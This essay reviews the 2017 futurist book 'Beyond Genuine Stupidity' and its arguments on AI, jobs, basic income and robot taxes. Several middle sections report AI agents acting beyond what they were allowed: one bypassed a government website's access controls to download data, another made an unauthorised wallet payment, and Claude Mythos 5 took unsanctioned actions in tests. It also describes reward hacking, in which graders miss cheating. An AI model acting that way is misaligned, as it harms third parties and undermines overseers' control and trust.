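# Beyond Genuine Stupidity: Ensuring AI Serves Humanity (2017), edited by Rohit Talwar

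## The book, its authors and its reception

*Beyond Genuine Stupidity: Ensuring AI Serves Humanity* is a collection of 26 short essays about artificial intelligence (AI). Its five authors all worked for Fast Future, a London firm that advises organisations about the future, and the firm's press published the book in late November 2017. The authors use "genuine stupidity" to mean narrow, short-term or alarmist thinking about AI. They want governments and businesses to start testing ways to cope with AI's effects on jobs, education and mental health before those effects are obvious.

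The book came out on 27 November, according to the publisher's announcement, which the recruitment trade site Onrec ran as *New book explores how to ensure AI has a positive impact*. Rohit Talwar, the lead author, said in it that the media were full of warnings that "the robots are coming", and that he and his colleagues wanted to get past the hype and discuss what people could do now. The Swiss bookseller Ex Libris lists the e-book, Talwar's *Beyond Genuine Stupidity* (2017), at 192 pages, or about seven pages a chapter, and the formats cost between $7.95 and $9.95. The book opened a series that the publisher meant as "a rapid read", in the words of a trade notice, FinTech Futures' *Beyond Genuine Stupidity*. Talwar and his co-editor, Maria Romero, address their introduction to business leaders "of today and tomorrow", to people whose lives AI might affect, and to "interested onlookers".

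Talwar is Fast Future's chief executive and a professional keynote speaker. He began his career in AI research at British Telecom and then moved to Andersen Consulting. According to *Rohit Talwar*, his profile at the agency Speakers Associates, he has given more than 1,500 keynotes and workshops in over 70 countries. Steve Wells, a strategist and futures analyst, was the firm's chief operating officer. Alexandra Whittington, its foresight director, specialised in scenario planning and taught on the futures programme at the University of Houston. April Koury ran the publishing side and had researched emerging economies and the future of travel. Romero was a researcher whose earlier work included a project for NASA's Langley Research Center. Judging by these biographies, only Talwar had done technical work on AI, and that was at the start of his career. All five had experience in thinking about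 the future for clients.

People at Fast Future wrote every chapter of the book, so readers should not expect open disagreement between the essays. The firm has also produced anthologies of outside experts, and Speakers Associates mentions books that draw on more than 60 futurists and practitioners.

### What the book covers

The book has four parts, according to the contents list on its Perlego page. The first has six chapters on society, among them "Artificial Intelligence – Five Societal Priorities" and "Living with the Enemy – Staying Human in the Era of Superintelligent Machines". The second has eleven on major industries, from healthcare and driverless cars to retail and IT security. The third has four on business, including "Hope is Not a Strategy", which is about keeping staff and keeping them productive. The last has five on jobs and the economy, including "Hire the Robots, Free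 the People" and an essay on whether to tax robots.

The industry chapters lean heavily towards office professions. Three of the eleven are about law firms, and accountants, architects and IT professionals get one each. Manufacturing has no chapter of its own. This probably reflects the people the firm was already talking to. A speakers' bureau notice, Speakers Connect's *Rohit Talwar, Futurist, Publishes New Book, Beyond Genuine Stupidity*, lists the law firm Linklaters and the accountants PwC among Talwar's clients. The publisher's blurb also mentions education, sales and business ethics. None of these appears in a chapter title, though the authors may discuss them under other headings.

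### Foresight, scenarios and the business of selling them

Fast Future calls itself a professional foresight firm. Foresight is the study of possible futures to inform present decisions, and its practitioners do not usually claim to know which one will happen. Their standard tool is the scenario, a story of one possible future that an organisation can use to test its plans.

In SCL's *Most Exponential Law Firms 2025* (2017), an article for the Society for Computers and Law, Talwar and Whittington explain how they build a story about the future. They research developments already under way, derive assumptions about how these might play out, and join the assumptions together with "some creative conjecture" to make a storyline, in this case an awards ceremony in 2025 for seven imaginary law firms. They consider such stories "far more powerful than predictions" because an organisation that has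 thought through several plausible futures does not rely on a single forecast. According to the announcement on Onrec, people who have rehearsed a radical change are also less shocked when it comes.

*Robo-Retail vs. Humanity at a Price?*, by Talwar, Wells and colleagues, tells two short stories about shops between 2020 and 2025. In the first, robots guide customers round the aisles by 2020, most customers prefer to buy online by 2022, and by 2025 the physical shops that still draw a crowd do so with immersive displays and robot tailors. In the second, customers pay extra for a live expert's advice in 2022, and by 2025 robot labour has made goods so cheap that the value lies in a human "Personal Shopper" who keeps the customer company. A retailer could test a plan against both stories. Cutting most of the sales staff looks sensible in the first and ruinous in the second, while the reverse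 is true of training them as advisers. A manager might therefore try a little of each until the direction is clearer.

However, both stories in the example assume, as the authors say, that automation takes over today's retail jobs. They differ only in whether new paid roles appear afterwards. A manager who had prepared for both would still have no plan for a future in which the machines work poorly and people keep working the tills. Scenarios protect an organisation only against the futures their writers include, and these two leave out the sceptics' case.

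The authors offer forecasts as well as scenarios. Talwar, Wells and their three colleagues all signed a newspaper article, *Eight human jobs that will be done by AI and robots*, which opens by stating that there is "no doubt" that AI and robotics will transform or eliminate many job roles over the next decade. A scenario set in 2025 was meant to make planners think, so it is no great criticism that 2025 turned out differently. But readers judging the book nine years on can fairly hold the authors to a flat statement about the next decade.

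The firm is unlikely to have published the book for sales alone. Its main business is keynote speeches, executive education, research and consulting. Speakers Associates currently quotes between $15,000 and $50,000 for a speech by Talwar. At $9.95 a copy, the book would need to sell about 1,500 copies to take in the lowest of those fees, before printing and distribution costs. Speakers Connect reprinted the publisher's description of the book and ended with an invitation to hire Talwar for an event.

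The book also seems to share material with Talwar's talks. In 2017 he gave a conference talk on the growth AI offered law firms, which the legal business blog Prism Legal covered under the heading of building the "exponential law firm". The book has a chapter called "Building the Exponential Law Firm".

None of this makes the essays wrong, but it does suggest an incentive to describe a future that is disturbing enough for clients to want advice and open enough for the advice to be worth paying for. Speakers Associates openly advertises Talwar's talks as a way to "destabilise complacent planning". The authors may well be right to warn against both complacency and despair, but readers who feel neither are also the market for their services.

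### The articles behind the chapters

The essays are not free to read. Perlego, a subscription library, has a free preview that ends partway through the introduction. But the authors also wrote many articles on the same subjects for trade magazines, news sites and blogs, both before and after the book came out, and these are the most accessible public record of their views.

Four of the articles share a title with a chapter. The SCL site published the one on law firms of 2025 in January 2017, ten months before the book, and the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with technological risks, posted it on its blog that July. The blog also carried the retail scenarios and, in September 2019, an essay on buildings in a world without jobs, Lifeboat Foundation's *Designing for a Post-Job Future* (2019). The fourth, "Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace – the Leadership Challenge", is listed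 on Talwar's author page, InnovationManagement's *Rohit Talwar*.

Other matches rest on subject alone:

- The newspaper article on eight jobs looks like a short version of "Dancing with Disruption – 20 Jobs that Could Be Transformed by AI". So does a piece on ten jobs that Talwar, Wells and colleagues wrote for *Training Journal*, with a further colleague, Helena Calle, in Romero's place.
- Talwar and Whittington (2017), in *An Opportunity Rich Horizon*, cover much the same ground for *Lawyer Monthly* as the chapter on building the exponential law firm.
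- Talwar, in *Leadership development challenge*, written for the website TrainingZone, takes up the theme of the leadership chapter.
- An article on the future of work by Wells, Whittington and Talwar for Reuters Events, a conference and business news company, probably belongs with "Rethinking Work and Jobs in the Exponential Era".

All of these links are inferences from titles and subjects. An article and a chapter with the same title may still differ, since the articles date from early 2017 to 2019 and the authors could have revised the text. The articles are therefore good evidence of what their authors believed, but weaker evidence of what a given chapter contains. Confirming a match would require comparing the article with the book itself.

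### How readers received it

Paul Levy, a senior researcher at the University of Brighton's Centre for Research in Innovation Management, wrote the fullest response, a review for the Association for Management Education and Development. His readers were specialists in organisation development, who help companies change how they work. In his warm review, also titled *Beyond Genuine Stupidity*, Levy thought that most writing on the future of AI was either in love with technology or apocalyptic, and found in this book "a realism" that he found lacking elsewhere. He called it accessible, said that the chapters held together despite the five authors, and recommended it to everyone in his field as essential reading.

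Levy's one real complaint concerns organisation design. The authors expect "blended" workforces in which people work beside AI systems and robots. They ask how a firm should supervise, motivate and reward such a workforce, but do not get far towards an answer. Levy notes that they leave the shape of these organisations "far more open and undefined" than the futures they imagine. He moves on quickly, partly because he sees the gap as new work for his own profession. The objection is more damaging than he allows, because the authors tell business leaders to prepare now, and leaders who accept that advice will want to know what kind of organisation to build.

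Levy's praise should also be discounted a little. He calls the book "academically grounded", but the related articles only partly support this. Wells, Whittington and Talwar name their sources for Reuters Events, including the Pew Research Center and a well-known Oxford study of jobs at risk from computers. In the SCL article, however, Talwar and Whittington say Airbnb has about 90 times as many room listings per member of staff as a typical hotel company, without giving a source. Levy also praises the book as a believable "prediction" of the world of work, although Talwar and Whittington ask people not to read scenarios as predictions. Busy executives probably read the stories the same way, given that a sympathetic specialist did.

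There is very little commentary on the book apart from Levy's. The notices in the trade press mostly repeat the publisher's text, including the phrase "compelling case", so the same praise appears on FinTech Futures, Speakers Connect and several booksellers' sites. Onrec's version adds quotations from three of the authors. There are also few responses from ordinary readers. The book's page on Literal, a site where people log and discuss books, has no reviews. Hoopla, a lending service for libraries, shows a zero, apparently a count of ratings, next to each title in Talwar's *Fast Future Book* series.

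Scholars seem to have taken equally little notice of the book. It is listed as Talwar, Wells and colleagues (2017) in *For Work / Against Work*, an online bibliography of debates about the place of work in life, but the abstract there is again the publisher's blurb. The listing does not show that any researcher used the book.

Talwar continued the series with two more books, *The Future Reinvented* and *A Very Human Future*, then published two collections of scenarios for the world after the pandemic, both called *Aftershocks and Opportunities*. In 2026 "A Very Human Future" is still the main theme of his speeches, and he argues that leaders adopting AI should put what happens to people at the centre of their strategy.

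## What the authors mean by "genuine stupidity"

The phrase reverses both words of "artificial intelligence", and the authors use it for a human failing, the "narrow, short-term, and alarmist thinking" mentioned in the book's description on Perlego. In a newspaper column of about 2018, Talwar applied it to governments. He wrote of a concern that many of them were avoiding the question of how to pay for the social costs of automation. They had ideological objections to basic incomes and robot taxes, and found such schemes complicated to design and hard to sell to the people who would fund them.

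Talwar seems to use "stupidity" to mean the refusal of capable people to think a problem through. A government can use the political risk of raising taxes, ideological objections or the complexity of the issue as an excuse for years, without working out what it would do if many people lost their jobs. The reasons themselves are odd things to call stupid. A minister who refuses to raise a tax because the taxpayers would vote her out understands her position, an ideological objection is a disagreement about values, and complexity is a decent reason for going slowly.

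The term does not cover people who use AI to do harm on purpose, since a fraudster may plan well and understand the technology better than his victims. *The real AI nightmare* (2024), an opinion piece in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, argues that human intentions are the main worry because an AI that does what people want is more frightening than one that does not.

The authors accept that people can be unsure about AI without being stupid. Talwar says in the same column that it is too early to know how fast AI will advance or how it will affect overall employment. He objects to people who treat that uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

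Misalignment is a different problem, because the fault lies in how the AI system behaves. Forlini's Fortune article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) defines it as a model failing to follow instructions, or taking actions that its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. A company that plans ten years ahead could still end up with a misaligned model.

It is less obvious why one label should cover both complacency and alarm. The authors presumably put them together because both can lead people to do nothing, since complacent people think preparation unnecessary and alarmed people may think it useless. But the authors sound alarmed themselves. Talwar, Wells and Whittington, in *Preparing for Inevitable Technological Disruption* (2017), call waiting "calamitously risky". One of the four scenarios in Talwar's column includes lawless shanty towns and, in some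 countries, a school leaving age of 11. Because the authors describe disasters themselves, they must use alarmist thinking to mean describing a disaster without proposing a response.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reported that a number of AI researchers and industry leaders now thought the risk of losing control of AI was urgent enough to justify slowing its development. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, had both said that they had slowed some of their training to improve safety. Whether such fears are right depends on evidence about AI systems, and calling them alarmist, as many readers in 2017 would have done, doesn't help to weigh that evidence.

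### The case against "wait and see"

The book's introduction, the 2017 article and Talwar's column all argue against waiting. On their account, AI is unlike earlier technologies, and nobody knows how fast or how far it will spread. Once large changes begin, they will set off others too quickly for an unprepared government to respond. Governments can already run experiments and simulations, so they should start before AI's effects are clear.

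In the introduction, Talwar and Romero say only that they "believe" AI is like no technology before it. They point to its range of uses, from medical diagnosis and construction to dating sites, but electricity spread at least as widely. A better reason to think AI is different is that it might speed up its own development, which electricity could not do. There is now some evidence of this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

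The conclusion may not need this premise. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, in a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, doubted that current systems were on track to general intelligence. He argued that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they have power in the world, but he still wanted governments to invest in workforce training, protection for the unemployed and cybersecurity. A government could prepare for AI much as it would for a recession, even if it thought the technology was quite ordinary.

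AI's effects are uncertain. Talwar cites 20-year forecasts ranging from the loss of four in five existing jobs to a 50 per cent rise in job openings. On the separate question of control, Cotra wrote in 2026 that researchers had no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine it. But the authors contradict their own statements of uncertainty. Talwar and colleagues put "inevitable" in the title of their article and write that automation will "inevitably" reduce jobs. Talwar also says that nobody knows how fast AI will advance, then says that it is advancing exponentially.

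The argument depends mostly on the claim that change will cascade. If change came slowly, a government could watch the first effects and respond in time. Talwar and colleagues assert that it will "cascade and accelerate rapidly", but their estimates concern how many jobs might go, and they give no evidence that the losses would come quickly. They wanted governments to train therapists for a mental health problem, worsened by job losses, that they thought would be major within two to four years. By the end of that period, a pandemic had put far more people out of work than AI had.

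Something closer to a cascade did happen in computer security. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, explained that attackers could now find and exploit at scale the weaknesses that organisations had long tolerated. The NCSC's news release, *Cyber chief* (2026), blamed "tech on the cheap". This is very much what the authors warn about, since organisations saved money for years by putting off repairs, and then the risk from having done so rose within months. It does not follow that jobs will go the same way, because an employer who wants to replace staff has contracts, customers and old habits to deal with, while an attacker needs nobody's permission to use a new tool.

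Talwar mentions small trials of basic income in Canada, Finland and Germany. However, these trials test how a few people behave when they receive money in an economy where most people have jobs, and the authors are worried about an economy where many do not. A simulation can cover that case, but it requires a figure for the job losses, which nobody knows. Talwar sensibly wants governments to model several scenarios, then separate the policies that would work in any of them from those that suit only one.

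Even so, Talwar goes too far when he says that there is "nothing to be gained from waiting". Early policy can be wrong, and waiting gives governments more information. If a government retrains a hundred thousand lorry drivers for other work and driverless lorries then arrive late, it will have spent the money and be short of drivers. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to steer while it is young, but people cannot yet foresee its effects, and that by the time they can, it is hard to change.

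Talwar partly concedes the point. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will get these schemes right at first, and one of his scenarios includes badly designed robot taxes that most firms find ways to minimise. He replies that he is asking for experiments, which can fail without doing much damage. This is a good answer for small trials. Suppose £20 million of trials has a one-in-fifty chance of saving a country £5 billion in some later crisis. The expected saving is £100 million, five times the cost, even though the trials will probably prove unnecessary.

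The same reasoning does not justify everything Talwar and colleagues propose. They also ask for a "massive expansion" of support for start-ups and a large increase in free adult education, both of which cost a great deal whether or not the crisis happens. Governments would need other reasons to fund them, and may well have some.

### Is AI "a hugely malleable tool"?

Preparation makes most sense if people can still decide what AI does, and the authors seem confident that they can. Levy's review quotes the book's view of technology as "a hugely malleable tool" whose role in the workplace "is up to us to decide". That sentence is about workplaces, and it fits poorly with a chapter called "Living with the Enemy", but the subtitle, "Ensuring AI Serves Humanity", expresses the same confidence.

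The attacks of autumn 2026 partly support the authors' view. Attackers used software that its makers had designed to test defences, so the tool was malleable. The defenders had choices too. Martin reports that the NCSC said in November that the weaknesses were all familiar, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

That reassurance may not last. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built. The NCSC now advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and fixing flaws within hours, so it still assumed that people could defend themselves if they moved quickly.

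Misalignment is more awkward for the authors than an attacker's use of AI as a tool, because the system does something that nobody asked for. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, acted outside their instructions. In one case that Forlini describes, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning included doubts about whether this was ethical. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it.

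Training may have encouraged this behaviour. An automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In an essay that Forlini quotes, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explained that if the grader misses the cheating, "it pays out anyway", and the model becomes more likely to cheat next time, even if no one intended this. In the hospital case, the grader was itself an AI model, and it marked some of the answers correct and others incorrect.

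METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If AI were as malleable as *Beyond Genuine Stupidity* suggests, its developers could make it safe by shaping it well. But the reviewers' main reason for thinking the risk low will weaken as the models improve.

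The authors could reply that people decide to deploy these systems, and human choices did matter in several of the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents that began with a configuration mistake. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online. OpenAI has since cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation.

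This reply is right about responsibility but weaker on control. Developers decide whether to run an agent, but they have much less control over what it does once it is running. A company cannot stop something it does not know about, and OpenAI took until August or September to find three of the four June cases it added in October. The people who ran the government website had no part in the decision to run the agent.

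### Whether governments waited

By 2026 some US states had begun to regulate the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the trade news site The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

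All three states acted before any AI catastrophe, as the authors would have wanted, though the first of the laws took effect eight years after the book was published. The laws also address a different danger from the one in Talwar's column, which is about lost jobs and tax revenue. Safety frameworks do nothing to prevent those losses.

The laws are also cautious. Much of what they require is disclosure, which lets a legislature learn what to regulate before it commits to a policy, instead of just waiting. This is close to the experiments that Talwar wanted. Its weakness is that a 72-hour deadline is of little use when a company takes two or three months to notice what its own agent did.

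### Later versions of the idea

Other futurists have since made similar arguments about human failings. Roger Spitz (2026), for example, asks whether "superstupidity" could be as dangerous as superintelligence. He mainly uses the term for trusting AI too much, so that people let algorithms replace their own understanding, hand over decisions and gradually lose the skill to make them. Talwar and his colleagues worry instead that people will fail to prepare for AI.

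Spitz also includes technical failure, naming accidents, misalignment and shortsightedness together as the things to fear. This fits the events of 2026 better than the older phrase does. But he stretches the word "stupidity" even further than *Beyond Genuine Stupidity* does, applying it to algorithms that act on bad data, and he offers no measurements of the lost skills.

David Wood agrees with much of the diagnosis but draws a more drastic conclusion. In *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (2025), a post on his blog dw2, he lists haste, tribal loyalty, overconfidence, short-term incentives and fatalism among the human flaws that make powerful AI dangerous. He opens with "Humanity has never faced a greater problem than itself", a line he had misremembered from a new book by Jerome Glenn, who wrote "intelligence" rather than "problem".

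Wood wants a global pause on any new kind of AI that could lead to self-improving general intelligence, until the world can be highly confident that the result would be beneficial. He puts the chance of a pause at about two in three, while one of his online critics put it at one in a hundred. Unlike "wait and see", a pause would require governments to act early, with independent monitoring and controls on the supply of advanced chips.

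## Job losses, basic income and robot taxes

Technological unemployment is the loss of work that follows when machines replace people faster than new jobs appear. Machines have always put some people out of work, so the worry is mostly about speed. Talwar and colleagues feared that new industries would be highly automated from the start and would have few jobs for people such as warehouse assistants and lorry drivers.

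In 2017 Talwar and his colleagues repeated estimates that up to 80 per cent of current jobs could be "digitised" within 20 years and that three or four jobs might be lost elsewhere for each new one. Talwar later cited the first estimate alongside a rival one of 50 per cent more work. He and his colleagues gave no source for any of the three.

### Where the figures came from

The 80 per cent figure may come from Stuart Elliott's *Anticipating a Luddite Revival*, a 2014 article in Issues in Science and Technology. Elliott read ten years of two technical magazines to see what research systems could do, then compared their abilities with those each occupation needs, as rated by the US Department of Labor on a seven-point scale. The systems had reached about level 4, and roughly 81 per cent of American jobs required nothing higher. Elliott wrote that, in principle, technology could displace 80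 per cent of current jobs while the other 20 per cent grew to absorb the whole workforce. He doubted that most people could retrain for the remaining jobs, many of them in medicine, science and law. He called his results "only suggestive" and was describing what might become possible over several decades.

In May 2014, the Angry Bear blog post *Eighty percent of current jobs may be replaced by automation* presented the figure as Elliott's conclusion. If Fast Future's number came through this post, the growing 20 per cent was left out along the way.

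The figure was popular with futurists. Jim Carroll made a similar prediction in 2016. Reviewing it ten years later in *Monday Mining*, Carroll (2026) wrote "Right instinct, wrong verb" and concluded that jobs had changed form but had not disappeared. This assessment is generous, since almost any job changes form in a decade.

The ratio of three or four jobs lost for each one created probably comes from the World Economic Forum's *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016). The Forum surveyed personnel and strategy chiefs at more than 350 large companies and forecast from their answers that 15 major economies would lose 7.1 million jobs and gain 2.1 million by 2020, or about 3.4 lost for each one created. The losses included ordinary redundancies as well as jobs lost to automation. For Britain, where the authors' firm is based, the same survey implied nearly three jobs gained for each one lost. In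 September 2018 the World Economic Forum (2018) forecast a net gain instead, with 133 million new jobs and 75 million displaced by 2022.

The 50 per cent has no obvious origin.

The 20-year period ends in about 2037, so it is too early to say that the 80 per cent figure was wrong. In a column of about 2022, Talwar again looked 20 years ahead, which moved the end date to about 2042. He thought it "highly conceivable" that many organisations would shed 70, 80 or even 90 per cent of their staff in that time.

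### Jobs by 2026

If 80 per cent of 2017's jobs were to disappear at an even pace over 20 years, about 36 per cent would be gone by 2026. No such loss has occurred, and American payrolls grew by more than ten million between the end of 2017 and 2025. But *Beyond Genuine Stupidity* predicts that change will accelerate, and if most of the losses were to come in the 2030s, employment in 2026 would look much as it does.

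Studies of particular occupations are more informative than figures for total employment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford used payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) to follow workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. The Budget Lab at Yale looked at the whole American labour market in October 2025 and found no discernible disruption. Both findings can be right, because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. The pattern looks similar in South Korea, where an OECD analysis cited by ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, found no clear fall in overall employment but some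 pressure on younger workers and routine jobs.

Employers blamed AI for more than 50,000 American job cuts in 2025, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Is AI Really Going to Take Your Job?*. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the year's cuts blamed on AI equal about one day of ordinary layoffs and dismissals. Some of those employers may have blamed AI because it made them look better than admitting to weak sales.

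The INSEAD article argues that when work becomes cheaper, people want more of it. When CT scans became cheaper, doctors ordered more of them and radiology departments hired more people. But demand has to grow enough to make up for the labour saved. If AI halves the labour in a legal contract, lawyers keep their jobs only if clients want twice as many contracts. The argument also assumes that a person must still do part of the work, which becomes less certain with each new AI model.

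All these figures come from a period when most firms had not adopted AI. A quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and the share is rising gradually. Among computing and publishing firms it is above 60 per cent. Low overall adoption may partly explain why job losses have been small so far, and it also means that the labour market has not yet been tested much.

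### Five jobs for governments

Talwar and colleagues urged governments to do five things at once:

1. Run trials of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without a work requirement, and universal basic services (UBS), which means free or funded access to things like transport, utilities and education.
2. Expand support for start-ups, so that people can create their own jobs.
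3. Spend more on research, including research with no clear financial return.
4. Rethink education at every level, with free evening classes for adults in empty school buildings, fewer pupils per teacher and lower charges for students.
5. Pay people to train as therapists while they still have jobs, ahead of a mental health problem that the authors expected to become major within two to four years.

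The case for basic income is that firms that replace their workers still need customers, and people without wages cannot buy what those firms make.

The second is the weakest as a response to unemployment. *Beyond Genuine Stupidity* calls a self-made job "far more immune" to automation, but about half of new American businesses close within five years, and software can take a start-up's market as easily as an employee's job.

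### What the income trials found

Talwar wrote in about 2018 that small basic income trials in Canada, Finland and Germany had produced "positive results". This was premature, because Finland didn't publish its first results until February 2019, and Ontario's government cancelled the Canadian trial before anyone could evaluate it properly.

The Finnish trial was the best designed of the early ones. For two years from January 2017, the state benefits agency Kela paid €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people, who kept the money if they found work. In the trial's second year they worked an average of 78 days, about six more than the comparison group. The government changed the rules for unemployment benefit halfway through, so the difference is hard to interpret. Recipients also reported being more satisfied with their lives.

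Ontario enrolled about 4,000 people on low incomes in its basic income trial. A single person could receive up to C$16,989 a year, minus half of anything they earned. The trial was due to last three years, but a new provincial government announced its end in July 2018 and payments stopped the following March. Many former recipients later told researchers that their health had improved, though those who replied to the survey may not have been typical.

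In 2017, a German charity was raffling off basic incomes of €1,000 a month, but the government was not running a trial. The charity later worked with the research institute DIW Berlin on a controlled experiment that gave 122 people €1,200 a month from 2021 to 2024. They kept working about 40 hours a week, like the comparison group, and felt better.

These results are decent evidence against the claim that a basic income would make everyone idle. But none of the trials was universal, none tested UBS, and in all of them the money came from outside the group receiving it. Paying £100 a week to each of Britain's roughly 55 million adults would cost about £286 billion a year, roughly three times what corporation tax raises. The government could save some of this on existing benefits, but it would still need a large new source of revenue.

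### How a robot tax would work

The authors use "robot tax" to mean any tax meant to make firms that automate pay towards the social costs of lost jobs, whether or not it is charged on machines. In *Should we start taxing robots before we reach unemployment?*, Talwar, Wells and Whittington suggest that the tax authority would set each company's bill by its sector, location, number of employees, and revenue or profit per employee. It would then make allowances for retraining current and former staff, helping start-ups, creating jobs among suppliers, and the income tax that employees pay.

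Suppose two firms each make £10 million in profit, one with 50 employees and the other with 400. Profit per employee is £200,000 at the first and £25,000 at the second, so the first would pay more tax unless it had earned large allowances. But the first might be an investment firm that has never employed more than 50 people, and the second a manufacturer that has just replaced 300 workers with robots. The formula penalises firms for having few staff, whether or not they have automated. A tax on staff reductions would apply to the manufacturer, but also to a firm that had shrunk because it lost customers.

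*Beyond Genuine Stupidity* proposes using simulations to find the "fairest and most transparent system", and suggests that an AI might run it, learning as firms try to reduce their tax bills. It is hard to see how such a system could be transparent. If the formula keeps changing, a company cannot work out in advance what it would save by keeping its staff, so the tax gives it little reason to keep them.

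Their model is the levy that drug companies pay on their sales to Britain's National Health Service (NHS), which limits profits while allowing for research costs. They would treat automation as the levy treats profits, and "investment" in people as it treats research. However, the NHS is by far the largest buyer of medicines in Britain, so it can bargain with its suppliers and knows what they have sold. No single customer is in that position with every firm that automates. In 2025 the levy on newer medicines reached 22.9 per cent of sales, and drug companies cited it among their reasons for cutting investment in Britain. That December the government agreed to keep the rate to 15 per cent or less.

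The money would go first to unemployment benefits or guaranteed incomes and services. Much of the rest would go to schools and universities, which would teach cooking, listening and mindfulness as well as skills for work. Yet the authors find it "difficult to believe" that a government could permanently ring-fence the revenue, and they ask whether fuel duty is spent on mending roads. They are probably right, which weakens their hope that funding schools would help people accept the robots.

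### Objections and replies

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had made the idea of a robot tax famous earlier in 2017 by proposing that a robot doing a person's job should be taxed at a similar level. Bruegel's *Taxing robots?* (2017) collects economists' reactions, most of them hostile.

Some thought that no law could define a robot. Noah Smith pointed out that it is very hard to tell a technology that replaces workers from one that helps them. Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, expected manufacturers to respond to a tax on robots by building the AI into other machinery. The book's formula doesn't require a definition of a robot, but as a result it taxes firms that may not have automated anything.

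Others feared that a robot tax would discourage investment. Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, called it "protectionism against progress" and argued that society should take the extra output and use other taxes to look after displaced workers. NYU Stern cites research in which firms that adopt robots add more jobs than firms that do not. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because growing firms are more likely to buy robots, and they may take business from rivals who then lay people off.

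Defenders of a robot tax reply that the tax system already favours machines. The law professor Ryan Abbott made this case in a public debate that Somers describes in *The case for taxing robots*. American employers pay a 6.2 per cent social security tax on wages, about $3,100 on a $50,000 salary, but no equivalent tax on a robot. In August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Gates added that a firm can usually write off a robot's cost straight away. His point is less persuasive, since firms can deduct wages too. The payroll tax does favour robots, but a government could remove that advantage by cutting the tax on workers, as Smith proposed, and then replace the lost revenue from another source.

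Abbott's opponent, the economics columnist Ryan Avent, won more of the audience's votes, though both men wanted to move some of the tax burden from labour to capital. Bruegel (2021) published a cautious defence of that broader idea, calling higher taxes on capital "worth revisiting".

The last worry is that a robot tax would send work abroad. The economist Tyler Cowen suggested that an employer facing the tax might move production overseas instead of hiring at home, and the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Robot tax would damage UK investment* warns that Britain could fall out of step with other countries. New Business' *Taxing the Robots* (2017), another version of the article, concedes that competition for multinationals could intensify without global agreements. The risk is greater for industries that can relocate, such as car manufacturing, than for those that must stay near their customers,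 such as supermarkets.

### What happened in South Korea

South Korea has come closest to testing a robot tax. *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* (Yoon, August 2017) reported that the government planned to reduce a tax credit for firms investing in automation. According to The Korea Times' *Don't tax the robot* (2025), the credit fell from 3 to 1 per cent for large companies and from 5 to 3 per cent for medium-sized ones, but stayed at 7 per cent for small firms.

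*Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025) used the change as a natural experiment and found that automation investment fell sharply in the industries with many affected firms. ITIF (2026) puts it at 28 per cent fewer robot installations, compared with the same industries in Japan. This is a surprisingly large response to a change of two percentage points, and other problems in Korean industry after 2018 may explain part of it.

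Firms with easy access to money bought fewer robots, hired more people and used their capital more productively, which suggests that the old credit had encouraged wasteful automation. Firms short of money simply invested less. Braun (2026), in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, reports that employment rose in the affected firms, whereas ITIF, which opposes robot taxes, calls the average effect on employment statistically insignificant. Either way, Summers's objection looks weaker here than in theory, because some of the lost investment was not worth making.

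The experiment was short. Deloitte's *Survey of Global Investment and Innovation Incentives* (2020) records a temporary increase in the credit from January 2020, and PwC's *Korea, Republic of* reports that the government merged the credit into a single investment credit a year later.

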